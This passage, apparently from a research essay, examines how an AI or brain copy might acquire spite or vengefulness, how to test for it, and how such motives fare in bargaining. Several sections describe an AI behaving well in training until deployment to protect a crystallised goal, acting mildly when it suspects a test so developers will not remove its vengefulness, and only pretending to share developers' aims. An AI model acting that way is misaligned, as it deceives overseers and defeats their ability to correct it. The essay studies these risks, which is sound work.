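Punishers were more likely to punish unfair returns than fair ones even when the trustee would never know. This effect was medium-sized (0.61, where 0.8 is conventionally large), compared with 1.08 in the open games. In secret, they also punished an unfair return more if the trustee had chosen it than if the computer had. The same pattern was weaker when the trustee had cheated somebody else.

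Afterwards the men rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Their deterrence ratings correlated with how much extra they had spent on open punishment (0.42), but their retribution ratings had essentially no correlation with how much they had spent on retribution (0.02). Self-report therefore seems to be a poor way to find out whether people who retaliate want harm for its own sake.

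The best reading of this experiment is that people have both motives, in differing amounts. *Does suffering suffice?*, a study of the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, reports that many people, though not most, punish in secret. A brain copy could therefore inherit an urge to retaliate that is partly an end in itself, or hardly one at all, depending on whose brain was copied.

Some of the extra spending in the open games may come from a wish to let the offender know how the punisher feels, rather than from a wish to deter. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, let players tell a partner who had cheated them how they felt. These players punished less than players who couldn't express their feelings at all. Expressing the feelings privately made no such difference. For punishers who want the offender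 to know, the harm may be a means of delivering a message, and a program that inherited this motive might be satisfied with telling the offender how angry it was.

Revenge also seems to be a poor means of feeling better. The Association for Psychological Science reports that most people don't feel good after taking revenge, and quotes the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer as saying that it has a low chance of satisfying the avenger. This doesn't settle what avengers want, because some may seek satisfaction and wrongly expect revenge to bring it, while others may want the offender to suffer whether or not they enjoy it.

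### How much of this happens outside the laboratory?

Raihani and Bshary point out that people are often unwilling to punish in real life when they have the chance. They can instead stop helping the offender, avoid him, throw him out of the group or arrange compensation for the victim. A player in a laboratory game can often only pay to punish or do nothing. People in small-scale societies also tend to punish less than Western students do, even in similar games.

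This is better evidence of how strong the urge is than of whether it is an end or a means, because a person can want to harm someone for its own sake and still decide that it isn't worth what they would give up. Strength also matters, because an agent has no reason to protect a wish too weak to act on.

According to the mismatch hypothesis, people punish in anonymous laboratory games as if others might find out, because human psychology evolved where few encounters were truly anonymous or final. Raihani and Bshary object that in several studies players punished more in the last round than in earlier ones. These players noticed that the game was ending, but did the opposite of what someone trying to deter others would do. Even if the hypothesis is right, mismatch could take two forms. Punishers who can't quite believe that nobody will find out are still using punishment as a means. If they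 do believe it and want the harm anyway, they want it as an end, and that desire evolved because it used to be useful.

They suggest that much punishment is competition. In one experiment they describe, a thief always took the same amount but could end up poorer than the victim, equally rich, or richer. Victims punished mainly when the thief ended up richer, so they seem to have minded being behind more than being robbed. The wish not to be behind may also be an end in itself, but it isn't vengefulness, and a program that had it could satisfy it by getting richer. It doesn't explain all punishment, because in another experiment in the review, cooperative players kept punishing even when this could not change the gap between them and their partner, while uncooperative players stopped.

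### Four routes through training

An AI system that isn't a copy of anyone could still acquire spite. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training might select for it.

Spite may be useful as a commitment device. If other agents can tell that a system would accept heavy losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands, and training will then favour the spite that intimidated them. The system would then want the harm as an end in itself. Macé and colleagues cite a theoretical result that selection won't favour preferences about other agents if nobody can observe them, so spite could arise this way only if rivals can see or infer what the system wants.

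Harming a rival can also raise a system's rank directly. Suppose one system scores 50 and its rival 52, and sabotage would lower the first system's score by 1 point and the rival's by 5. If developers keep whichever system scores higher, they will keep the saboteur, which wins 49 to 47. If they select on absolute scores, the saboteur gains nothing and loses a point. The winner may have learned to pursue first place, with sabotage as a means, or to pursue its rivals' failure as an end. Both versions get the same reward in training, so it is uncertain which one the winner has learned. If sabotage is only a means, the system will leave others alone where nobody is ranking them.

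With imitation, the result depends more on the people who supply the examples. Macé and colleagues consider a system that learns to reproduce the behaviour of someone who often retaliates without benefiting. The system might acquire a spiteful objective because it predicts this behaviour well, and retaliation would then be an end in itself. The hidden-punishment results make this more worrying, because some people punish even in secret, which a rule of pure deterrence would not predict. But the system might also learn to predict avengers, as a novelist can, without sharing their desires. And if it learned from people's explanations as well as their conduct, it might say it retaliates to deter others, whatever its motive.

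Faulty generalisation can produce spite without any of these pressures, or magnify a small amount of it. Macé and colleagues suggest that disproportionate human revenge may be an example, because an urge that evolved for deterrence now extends to cases where it deters nobody. They mention religious doctrines of eternal torment as an extreme form of retribution. If a system wants to cause harm even where it achieves nothing, harm has become an end in itself. Harm is still a means if the system wants only safety and mistakenly believes that savage punishments provide it, and better evidence should correct that belief.

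They add that training may find a wish to punish more easily than a strategy of working out when punishment is worthwhile. Both require a way of recognising wrongdoers, but the strategy also requires predicting what everybody will do next. So training may produce a wish to punish as an end in itself, even where punishment as a well-calculated means would have scored just as well.

A means could also become an end. Macé and colleagues describe a possible course of training in which a system starts with various rough motives that help it score well, and some of them later form a stable goal. "Harm those who cheat" might begin as a rule of thumb and become something the system wants for its own sake. They don't claim that anyone can yet predict which motives would survive training.

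### The grim trigger

A grim trigger can be harsher than necessary. For example, suppose two agents play repeatedly, with a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Cheating once gains an agent 2 points. If its partner responds by refusing to cooperate for a while, each round of refusal costs the cheat 2 points, which has to be discounted by the chance that the round happens at all. One round of punishment costs the cheat 1.8 on average, slightly too little to deter it. Two rounds cost

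$$2(0.9 + 0.9^2) = 3.42$$

which is enough. Permanent punishment has an average cost of

$$2(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \cdots) = 18$$

to the cheat, and the same to the agent carrying it out.

Once both agents have learned to cooperate, an agent that would punish defection for two rounds and one that would punish it forever each score 3 in every round. Because their rewards are equal, training can't correct the second for being far harsher than it needs to be. Nor can it distinguish an agent that follows a rule of permanent punishment from one that would *enjoy* carrying it out. The difference appears later, perhaps after deployment, when a garbled message makes a loyal partner look like a cheat.

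Macé and colleagues present this as a toy example. In real training, agents cheat while they are still learning, so harsh punishers may do worse until cooperation becomes stable. Developers can also introduce occasional errors on purpose, which would put permanent punishers at a disadvantage and favour the two-round version. Macé and colleagues also propose searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising any spiteful behaviour that results. All of these work by making an agent carry out the threat during training.

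### Secret, final and useless

The natural test is whether an agent will still spend resources on punishment when it believes that nobody else will learn of it, that it will never deal with the offender again, and that the harm brings no other advantage, such as the return of stolen property or a higher rank. An agent that punishes only for the sake of later effects shouldn't spend anything. An agent that wants the harm itself should spend something if each unit of resources does enough harm. One with the function $x + 0.5h$ will punish only if each unit does more than 2 units of harm, so the test has to include punishments that do a lot of harm with few resources. It should also include offenders who did harm by accident, because an agent that punishes accidents as readily as deliberate harm is probably generally spiteful rather than vengeful.

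An agent could fail this test without wanting harm. *Does suffering suffice?* raises the possibility that secret punishers are following a heuristic, and keep protecting their reputation out of habit when it isn't at stake. A capable agent might drop such a habit once somebody pointed it out, so the tester should explain the situation and run the test again. The agent may also doubt that the punishment is secret. Or it may have committed in advance to punishing every offence, because a reputation for making no exceptions is valuable. It would then carry out a useless punishment without wanting harm, like the port program that shut out the saboteur's ships.

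One way to reduce this last confusion is to offer the agent a choice between a real punishment that nobody hears about and a fake one that everybody believes in. Carlsmith and colleagues observe that, on a strict view of deterrence, a punishment doesn't have to be real as long as people believe it is. An agent that cares only about deterrence should therefore choose the fake punishment, while a vengeful agent should prefer the real one. An agent whose rule explicitly forbids faking might also prefer the real one.

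A vengeful agent could also pass the test if it wants the offender to know who punished him and why, because secrecy rules that out. The tester could instead let the offender learn of the punishment just before shutting him down for good, when it can no longer change his behavior. A more calculating agent might suspect a test and behave mildly, since it would lose less by forgoing one act of revenge than by having its developers remove its wish for revenge.

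Even an agent that openly pays for useless revenge might want relief from its anger more than it wants to cause harm. To tell these motives apart, the tester would have to offer to remove the anger as well and see whether the agent still wanted to pay for revenge.

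## What would an agent with conflicting motives do with its vengeful ones?

A program copied from a human brain might not have settled how much weight to give each of its desires. It might want to hurt a man who cheated it and also want to live at peace with everyone.

An agent with conflicting motives has a reason to settle the conflict. Suppose it is angry every Monday and spends 10 units of resources wrecking the warehouse of someone who cheated it, then is sorry every Tuesday and spends 10 units repairing it. After four weeks it has spent 80 units and the warehouse is still standing. It could have wrecked the warehouse once for 10 units if it had stayed angry, or left it alone and spent nothing if it had stayed sorry. Each of these policies serves its own motive better than alternating does, but that doesn't settle which one the agent should choose.

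### How an agent might settle the conflict

The agent could act on the stronger urge. If the wish for revenge has a strength of 6 and the wish for peace a strength of 4, it takes revenge. Or it could ask which wish it would rather have. A slight shame about revenge could then lead it to choose peace, even if the shame is much weaker than either wish.

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares describes someone who greatly enjoys being snide about his opponents but has a hint of doubt about it. On reflection, the doubt eventually makes him stop, even though the pleasure was much stronger. Soares thinks the relative strength of such feelings is little evidence about which will win as someone gets better at reflecting. So predicting what an agent will do with its vengefulness requires knowing which other motives guide its self-examination, as well as how strong the vengefulness is.

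Small differences in how an agent resolves its conflicting motives can lead to opposite results. Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. If it notices the inconsistency, it could become nice to people it can't see, or stop being nice to anybody. Vengefulness can be just as inconsistent. An agent might want to punish a man who insulted it to its face, yet feel nothing about a company that did it far more harm by stealing from it through a clerical trick. It could become consistent by hating the company too, or by treating the insult as calmly as the theft.

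Ngo (2023) describes a more orderly process in *Value systematization*. An agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for preserving its current values and goals. He cites moral foundations theory, which holds that human morality has five foundations, and says many Westerners now treat avoiding harm as the basic one and the other four as means to it.

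Suppose an agent wants cheats to suffer, promises to be kept and the weak to be safe. It might simplify these motives by deciding that all it really cares about is preventing harm. It would then punish cheats only as a means to that end, having turned its vengefulness into a retaliatory policy. But it could also simplify them by deciding that all it really cares about is people getting what they deserve, and go on to avenge strangers.

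A vengeful motive might also not fit into any broader value. Ngo suggests that if an agent merges all its values except one, the remaining one will look disproportionately complex, and the agent could simplify itself a good deal by dropping it. Vengefulness seems a likely candidate, since it requires so much detail about who counts as a wrongdoer and how much harm is enough. A conservative agent would be more reluctant to drop it. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need to simplify more.

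### What the agent counts as a flaw

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, accept that wiser people may tend to choose harmony when it conflicts with spite, but they regard this as a fact about some humans, not a law for all minds. They argue that an AI that can edit itself will fix what *it* considers a flaw. They point out that a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably become more dangerous, and that some people who could edit their own brains would change themselves for the worse and never reverse it.

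*Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* says that an AI's preferences about its own preferences are likely to be as strange as its other preferences. So an AI may well change its goals as it gets smarter, but there is no particular reason for the change to be towards kindness.

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments with one that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The first has a reason to improve, because good predictions help with almost any goal. The second sees no reason to change what it wants, because wanting enormous cheesecakes is an effective way to get them.

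A vengeful agent has both kinds of oddity. If it ruins the wrong man, it has failed by its own standards, so it would want to correct false accusations and exaggerated memories of what others did to it. If most of its anger rested on such mistakes, correcting them could be enough to make it fairly peaceful. But if its anger rested on accurate beliefs, reflection would just make it better at revenge.

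Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have a conflict between spite and harmony, because they think AIs by default lack all the mechanisms behind human motivation. They expect conflicts between stranger drives, such as one that leads a chatbot to inflame users' psychosis and another that leads it to make things up. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI has human scruples, but it is also a reason to doubt that it would have anything much like human vengefulness. An AI that learned to bear grudges by imitating people could well have learned their misgivings about grudges from the same examples, and a copy of a human brain would inherit both.

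Yudkowsky and Soares's view seems more plausible for a system that became spiteful because its developers kept whichever system beat its rivals, since nothing in such a contest would make it ashamed of spite.

### From curiosity to revenge

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason an AI might delete some of its drives. They describe curiosity as a rule of thumb that stands in for calculating how much a piece of information is worth. An AI smart enough to do the calculation may conclude that it no longer needs the impulse and remove it, unless it has come to value curiosity for its own sake. Humans do value it that way, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this wasn't inevitable.

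They don't apply this argument to revenge, but it extends easily. If vengefulness evolved because it deterred attacks, it too is a rule of thumb, used in place of calculating when punishment is worthwhile.

Suppose people wrong an agent ten times, and punishing each wrong would use up 4 units of its resources. Five of the punishments would each prevent later losses of 10 units, and the other five would prevent nothing. If the agent can't tell which are which, an urge to punish every wrong is useful, because it uses up 40 units and saves 50. Once the agent can tell, it can punish only the five wrongs that matter, using up 20 units and still saving 50. Its gain rises from 10 to 30, so it has a reason to replace the urge with the calculation. (This assumes that the agent's rivals respond only to what it does, and never to its motives.)

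Now suppose the agent wants the harm for its own sake, and each punishment does harm worth 6 units to it. If it keeps punishing every wrong, it scores $10 + 60 = 70$. If it punishes only to deter, it scores $30 + 30 = 60$. It can still use its improved predictions to judge when punishment deters, but it would give up something it values if it punished only in those cases.

An AI would therefore not always delete a drive it isn't fond of. The second agent keeps its vengefulness only because it counts the harm when it compares the two options. A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* made a similar point about kindness, asking what criterion an agent uses to choose between the possible results if its final values are changing and not just its means. The curiosity argument answers this for an urge that affects what the agent does but isn't part of the standard it uses to make plans. For example,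 someone who flinches from spiders he knows are harmless would happily lose the flinch.

Whether a brain copy's vengefulness is like the flinch probably depends on the person and the grudge. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people easily become attached to things they first valued only as a means to something else, like the familiar drive to a grocery store. Someone who has planned revenge for twenty years may be attached to it in the same way, while someone who just snaps at rude drivers may not be.

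Timing could matter too. Another commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* thought that an agent that already values altruism for its own sake, and endorses doing so, will avoid resolving its other conflicts in ways it can foresee would destroy the altruism. The commenter suggested that a value is most at risk when the agent has partly absorbed it but not yet endorsed it. If so, that would also be the best time to get rid of vengefulness.

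The argument is only partly reassuring, because kindness can also be a substitute for calculation. Soares suggests that an AI might decide game theory is the right way to deal with others and replace its kindness with tools that do the same job. An agent that replaced both its vengefulness and its kindness this way would stop hurting people for the sake of it, but would also lose kindness as a reason to spare them.

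### Would working out its goals make an agent kinder?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is more hopeful. He first argues that most goals are vague. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, has to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long does. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its final goal is.

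Petersen argues that an AI can learn its final goal by looking for the set of goals and beliefs that fit together best, treating none of them as beyond revision. One objection is that the AI can only learn its goal by checking it against some standard, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen replies that the standard here is coherence, which can guide the AI's reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

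Petersen thinks a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who, in the way Parfit described, doesn't care what happens to her on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks this looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with odd tastes.

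But a program can copy itself or build successors, so there may be no sharp line between its future self and another agent that carries on its goals. There may also be no sharp line between its past self and its designers. They built it to pursue their goals, just as it builds successors to pursue its own, so it should consult their goals to learn what its own mean. The designers also inherited goals from other people. Petersen concludes that the AI would look for coherence among everyone's goals, and that this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

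Petersen considers a mad scientist who builds an AI to turn everything and everyone into paperclips, to take revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. The AI would see that the scientist, like itself, inherited her goals, and would find no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It would therefore have to reconcile her wish for revenge with what everyone else wants, presumably including the boss. If Petersen is right, not much inherited vengefulness would survive that reconciliation.

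Vengefulness is vague enough for the argument's first step. An agent that wants a thief to suffer has to decide what to do if the thief has forgotten the theft, or if there are now three copies of him. But it can answer these questions in many ways and still want somebody to suffer, because being unsure about unusual cases doesn't make it unsure about the clear ones.

It is harder to accept that blurred boundaries between agents imply shared goals, because a blurred boundary can still leave clear cases on either side. An agent might not know whether a heavily edited copy of itself counts as its successor and still be quite sure that its enemy doesn't.

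Learning what others want is also different from wanting it for them. An agent with the function $U = x - s\,y$ has good reason to study its rival's goals closely so that it can frustrate them. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to the idea that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. Gibbard thinks a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen hopes to answer this objection with his claims about successors and predecessors, but the objection stands if those claims fail.

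Petersen admits that his argument may not apply to goals simple enough to specify in advance. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued against Soares that AI will quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice to humans, roughly as humans are to animals. The LessWrong post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* describes this dispute as unresolved. Slight niceness might be enough to turn an agent against its spite if the two motives were nearly balanced, though many people who are somewhat nice to animals are also vengeful.

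### What people would change in themselves

We have some evidence of what people would do if they could edit their characters. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to enhance various traits. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

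*Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015) describes a study in which participants rated empathy and kindness the most fundamental of 19 traits. Only 13% were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the lowest figures in the study.

So an agent that could edit itself might not rush to become kinder, but that doesn't mean it would refuse to become less vengeful. The drugs were supposed to improve desirable traits, and many participants may have thought they were kind enough already. Their refusals also depended on wording. When Riis and colleagues used advertising taglines that described a drug as *enabling* people's fundamental selves instead of enhancing them, participants no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental traits. Carter doubts that this would work for empathy or kindness, because the taglines concerned social comfort, which participants had rated as less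 fundamental.

Sleep, Lamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Personality disorder traits*, studied 197 participants, each paired with an informant who described them. People with higher levels of pathological traits wanted to lower them to below the neutral point of the scale, but not to the even lower levels that other people wanted for themselves. If vengeful people are similar, many would reduce their vengefulness without eliminating it.

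A later study by Sleep, Donald Lynam and Joshua Miller surveyed 497 American adults, about half of whom met the screening criteria for a personality disorder. Dolan (2021) reports in *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments* that most of them weren't interested in changing their personalities, although people with more pathological traits were more interested. About 23% wanted to become more antagonistic, while 8% wanted more negative emotion and 10% wanted to be more detached.

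The participants saw benefits in antagonism, such as standing up for themselves. One said it had damaged personal relationships, but aggression often led to promotions and new accounts. This is a reason to want antagonism as a means to other things. Someone who could get the promotions without the aggression might be glad to give it up, and a highly capable program would probably have more ways to achieve its goals.

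All this is weak evidence about AI. Antagonism in these studies means being manipulative, deceitful and grandiose, which isn't the same as wanting wrongdoers to suffer. The participants were asked about changes they couldn't simply make, and Sleep and Miller found that many saw change as too difficult or didn't know how to do it. A program that could rewrite itself would have neither problem. Above all, the participants judged their own traits by human standards. We may therefore learn a little from their answers about a brain copy, but very little about a system that became spiteful in training and has no human sense of what is shameful.

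### When motives crystallise

Macé and colleagues ask whether training an AI to be less spiteful would still leave it less spiteful if it were misaligned and its rough motives had settled into one goal. The answer depends partly on how path-dependent that process is.

If path dependence is high, they expect events to happen in this order:

1. The AI starts with a set of rough motives, $P_t$, which change over the training time $t$ and eventually earn it high reward.
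2. At some time $T$, some of these motives "crystallize" into a fairly coherent goal, $g(P_T)$.
3. The AI now understands how its training works. It realises that the best way to achieve its goal is to keep earning high reward until it gets out into the real world.

Developers would therefore have to act before $T$. After that, the AI behaves well in training whatever its goal is, so developers would see little bad behaviour to correct.

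If path dependence is low, the order of events hardly matters, and the final goal depends only on what the training rewards overall and which solutions the network tends to find. Suppose two training runs differ only in the first tenth. In one, the developers keep whichever of two rival systems scores higher, which rewards sabotage, and in the other they judge each system by its own score. With low path dependence, both runs would produce much the same system, whereas with high path dependence the first could produce a spiteful system and the second a peaceful one. Developers who wanted less spite would therefore have to change what they rewarded throughout training if path dependence were low.

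For the plan to work under high path dependence, Macé and colleagues say developers must be able to predict which motives a training process will produce, and whether the goal that forms from them will be more or less spiteful. Under low path dependence, the AI must adopt a goal that resembles what its training rewards, and that goal must carry over to new situations as intended. The plan fails if the network tends towards an unrelated goal and only pretends to share the developers' aims.

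Predicting the AI's goal from its motives may be the hardest part, since it means predicting how the AI will settle conflicts between them. Soares has argued that the outcome would be highly unpredictable even if developers could shape the early motives. Macé and colleagues thought in 2023 that the debate was too undeveloped to support a strong conclusion either way.

They also say they would give up if they discovered that motives to harm others consistently fail to become part of the final goal, even when those motives were widespread earlier in training. Less spiteful training would then be unnecessary, because the spite would disappear without it. If it were unpredictable which motives became part of the final goal, the spite might well survive, and developers wouldn't know which training to choose.

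Ngo gives some reasons to expect early motives to last. Training changes a network in small steps, so its values should change slowly by default, and its earlier layers may be harder to change than its later ones. But *Value systematization* suggests that an AI might not work out its values until it meets something unfamiliar after training. Ngo compares such an AI to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. So if developers find no coherent wish for revenge at the end of training, the AI may not have settled its values yet.

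If a slight doubt can defeat a strong pleasure, teaching an AI to disapprove of revenge might do more than halving the strength of its vengeful urge, even if the disapproval left the urge just as strong. Halving the urge might achieve nothing if the AI approves of it and later decides to build on it. But the AI would have to keep its disapproval while it settled its other conflicts, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect small differences at this stage to have large effects. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had on a particular day when they were about six, and who aren't sure they would ever have had it on another day.

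## When does a real taste for revenge pay in bargaining?

An agent can gain from being vengeful without ever taking revenge. If a rival knows that the agent would hurt any attacker, even at a loss to itself, the rival may decide not to attack. This is an example of commitment value, which is what an agent gains because others believe it will carry out a threat or promise even at a loss. Commitment value could give an agent a reason to keep its vengefulness, or to acquire some, even if it would otherwise have no use for revenge.

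### From hot tempers to revenge terms

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed the commitment value of decision rules in 1960. For example, a family that never pays kidnappers may be safer than one that considers each ransom on its merits. But the rule only helps if the family would stick to it. *Credible Threats* (2025) points out that Schelling assumed people could commit to their threats, or that others would believe them, and didn't explain this by anger or frustration.

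Other economists used emotions to fill the gap. Jack Hirshleifer put the proposal in the title of *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank developed it in a book the following year. Collins (2012) summarises the argument in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when doing so is against their interests. Someone who spends a day in court over a $20 debt is worse off that day, but people who know she would do this will probably pay her back.

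*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) reports a test of part of this idea in the ultimatum game. Proposers received a written threat that demanded either an even split or 70% of the money. They offered more in response to the 70% demand when it came with an angry face rather than a neutral one. The expression made no difference when the demand was for an even split, which was already credible. So anger seems to help most when a threat would otherwise be hard to believe. The experiment measured only how proposers reacted, so it doesn't show that angry people are more likely to carry out their threats.

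Unlike people, a program that can edit itself could simply decide to have a temper. It could add "a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly" (Omohundro, quoted by Miller and colleagues) and show the term to its rivals.

Miller and colleagues think three conditions account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function like this:

1. It expects the change to make it better off, as measured by its old utility function.
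2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, but unlikely to hold unless the other two do. An AI that was by far the most powerful agent in its environment wouldn't have to worry about how others treated it, so it wouldn't need a deterrent.

### A deterrence game

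Suppose a rival can attack an agent. If it attacks, the rival gains 4 units and the agent loses 10. The agent can then retaliate, in which case the agent loses another 3 units and the rival loses 8.

If the agent cares only about its own resources, it won't retaliate, because that would increase its loss from 10 to 13. The rival foresees this and attacks. But if the agent has a visible taste for revenge, and hurting an attacker is worth more than 3 units to it, it will retaliate. Attacking would then leave the rival with $4 - 8 = -4$, so the rival holds back and the agent avoids losing 10 units. An agent with no interest in revenge would therefore have a reason, by its own standards, to acquire the taste.

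Some attacks may happen by mistake, however visible the taste is. If they happen at a rate of $e$, the vengeful agent loses $13e$ on average, since it loses 10 units from each mistaken attack and 3 more by retaliating. With one mistake in every ten encounters, it loses 1.3 units on average, much less than the 10 an agent without the taste would lose to a rival that always attacked. The vengeful agent does worse only when $e$ is above $10/13$, or about 0.77.

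This assumes that the rival would otherwise attack every time. If nobody wanted to attack, an agent without the taste would lose $10e$ to accidents and a vengeful agent would lose $13e$, so the taste would add $3e$ to the agent's losses without deterring anyone. With a mistake rate of 0.1, the taste leaves the agent better off if more than one rival in thirty would otherwise attack on purpose. The taste doesn't help against a rival that gains more than 8 units from attacking, because that rival will attack anyway and the agent will lose 13 instead of 10.

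If the agent values each unit of harm to an attacker at $v$, it retaliates when $8v$ is more than the 3 units it loses by retaliating, so $v$ has to be above 0.375. A stronger taste for revenge deters this rival no better. It would help against a rival that could raise that loss, say to 6 by building defences, since $v$ would then have to be above 0.75. But an agent with a $v$ of 5 would accept a loss of up to 40 units to punish an accident.

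A very strong taste for revenge could even stop the agent from wanting to deter attacks. Suppose $v$ is 2 and the agent counts revenge as a positive good. It loses 10 units when attacked and 3 more when it retaliates, but gains 16 from the revenge, so it ends up 3 ahead. It would prefer to be attacked and might hide its vengefulness to encourage this. But a vengeful agent might instead regard an unpunished wrong as bad and punishment as merely putting things right, in which case it would still prefer to be left alone.

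The taste for revenge must also be directed only at a rival that attacks. An agent with strong general spite would give up 3 units to take 8 from its rival whether or not the rival attacked. A rival that held back would lose 8, but one that attacked would lose only 4, so it would do better to attack. The spiteful agent would then lose 13 units, more than if it had no taste for harm. Vengefulness deters the rival because the rival can avoid punishment by not attacking.

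Rivals can also exploit general spite. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it. It visibly changes its utility function so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal. This trick could lead a spiteful agent to waste its resources on something its rival wanted before the change. A deterrent agent would be harder to trick, because it would have no interest in frustrating a rival that hadn't attacked it.

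Even a purely vengeful agent can count too many things as wrongs. Suppose two vengeful agents both treat any harm as a wrong, including punishment they have earned. One attacks the other by accident, and the victim retaliates. The victim has now lost 13 units. If the first agent hits back and the victim retaliates again, the victim loses another 11 units, 8 from the blow and 3 from its own retaliation. After two more such exchanges, it will have lost 46 in total. A taste for revenge that made an exception for deserved punishment would deter deliberate attacks just as well, and the fighting would end after the first retaliation.

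An agent that inherits vengefulness should also consider what rivals would conclude if it deleted the motive. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about honesty, comparing an AI that could visibly rewrite itself to someone who could cast a spell that forced her to tell the truth. If everyone knew she could cast it before a trial or a first date, they would trust her less when she didn't. Similarly, if an agent chose not to have a taste for revenge, rivals might conclude that it didn't intend to fight back.

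### Insisting on a share

Threats also affect how agents divide things. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them would get enormous disutility from receiving less than 80% of the money, the other will probably let it have $80, but if both have this utility function, both get nothing.

To make its demand for at least $80 credible, an agent has to hate *agreeing* to less. If it only hated *ending up* with less than $80, it would hate getting nothing just as much, so it would still prefer $20 to nothing.

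Vengefulness can have this effect. Suppose an agent regards any offer below $80 as a wrong and, once wronged, gives its rival's money a weight of $-v$. If the rival offers it $x$ dollars, accepting is worth $x - v(100 - x)$ and rejecting is worth 0, so it rejects any offer below

$$\frac{100v}{1+v}$$

dollars. This comes to $80 when $v = 4$, which is a ferocious amount of vengefulness, since the agent would give up nearly $4 to deprive its rival of $1.

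If two agents without such a demand would split the money evenly, the first agent gets:

| | Rival makes no demand | Rival insists on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent makes no demand** | $50 | $20 |
| **Agent insists on $80** | $80 | $0 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agent does best to insist if its rival will give in, and to give in otherwise. If many agents fixed their demands in advance and then met at random, insisting and not insisting would pay equally well when 60% of them insisted. They would then average $32 each, compared with $50 each if nobody insisted.

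An inherited demand has an advantage here because it is already in place. A rival that can see the demand and is still free to choose its own does best by settling for $20. The advantage disappears if the rival inherited the same demand.

A milder taste avoids that danger. An agent with a $v$ of 1 that resents only offers below $50 will refuse to take less than half, which is the most that two agents can both insist on and still reach a deal. It gets $50 when it faces a rival that makes no demand, and $50 when it faces an exact copy of itself. If a rival insists on $80, neither gets anything, so the rival has a reason to demand less.

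Real negotiations are more complicated. Miller and colleagues say that we should be very uncertain about how an AI would change its utility function to negotiate better, because we don't know what sort of negotiations it will expect or learn about. They also find it hard to say what counts as blackmail. Refusing to settle for less than $80 seems close to blackmail, but asking for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista refusing to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An agent that wanted revenge on blackmailers would have to draw this line somewhere, and if it drew the line badly, it would end up feuding with people who were only charging the normal price.

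A taste for revenge could still be valuable if it were aimed at the right targets. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier draft of the same paper, that a blackmailer would, other things being equal, choose the victim with the least desire to take revenge at a loss to itself. In the published version, they suggest that an AI could make itself value revenge on agents that attempt "Pascal's mugging", which is demanding resources by threatening something so terrible that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing them over.

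Macé and colleagues accept that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful, so removing spite could leave the AI worse off. That would be bad if the AI shared human values. They expect the effect to be fairly small, because competitors may not know enough about what shaped the AI's preferences, or may have committed to a way of bargaining that doesn't depend on how spiteful the AI is.

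### When one side's push makes the other yield

General spite fails as a deterrent, but it can benefit the spiteful player in other types of competition. Economists have studied this with indirect evolutionary game theory, in which material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Heifetz and colleagues analyse it as a "types game", in which each player in effect picks a preference and receives the material payoff it leads to. The same mathematics describes an agent that cares only about material payoffs and chooses a utility function for its future self.

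Take two firms that sell the same product at no cost to themselves. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, the price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$, and firm 1's profit is

$$\pi_1 = q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$$

Suppose firm 1 maximises $\pi_1 + \tau_1\pi_2$, where $\tau_1$ is the weight it gives its rival's profit. The weight is negative if the firm is spiteful. For any output by its rival, firm 1 does best by producing

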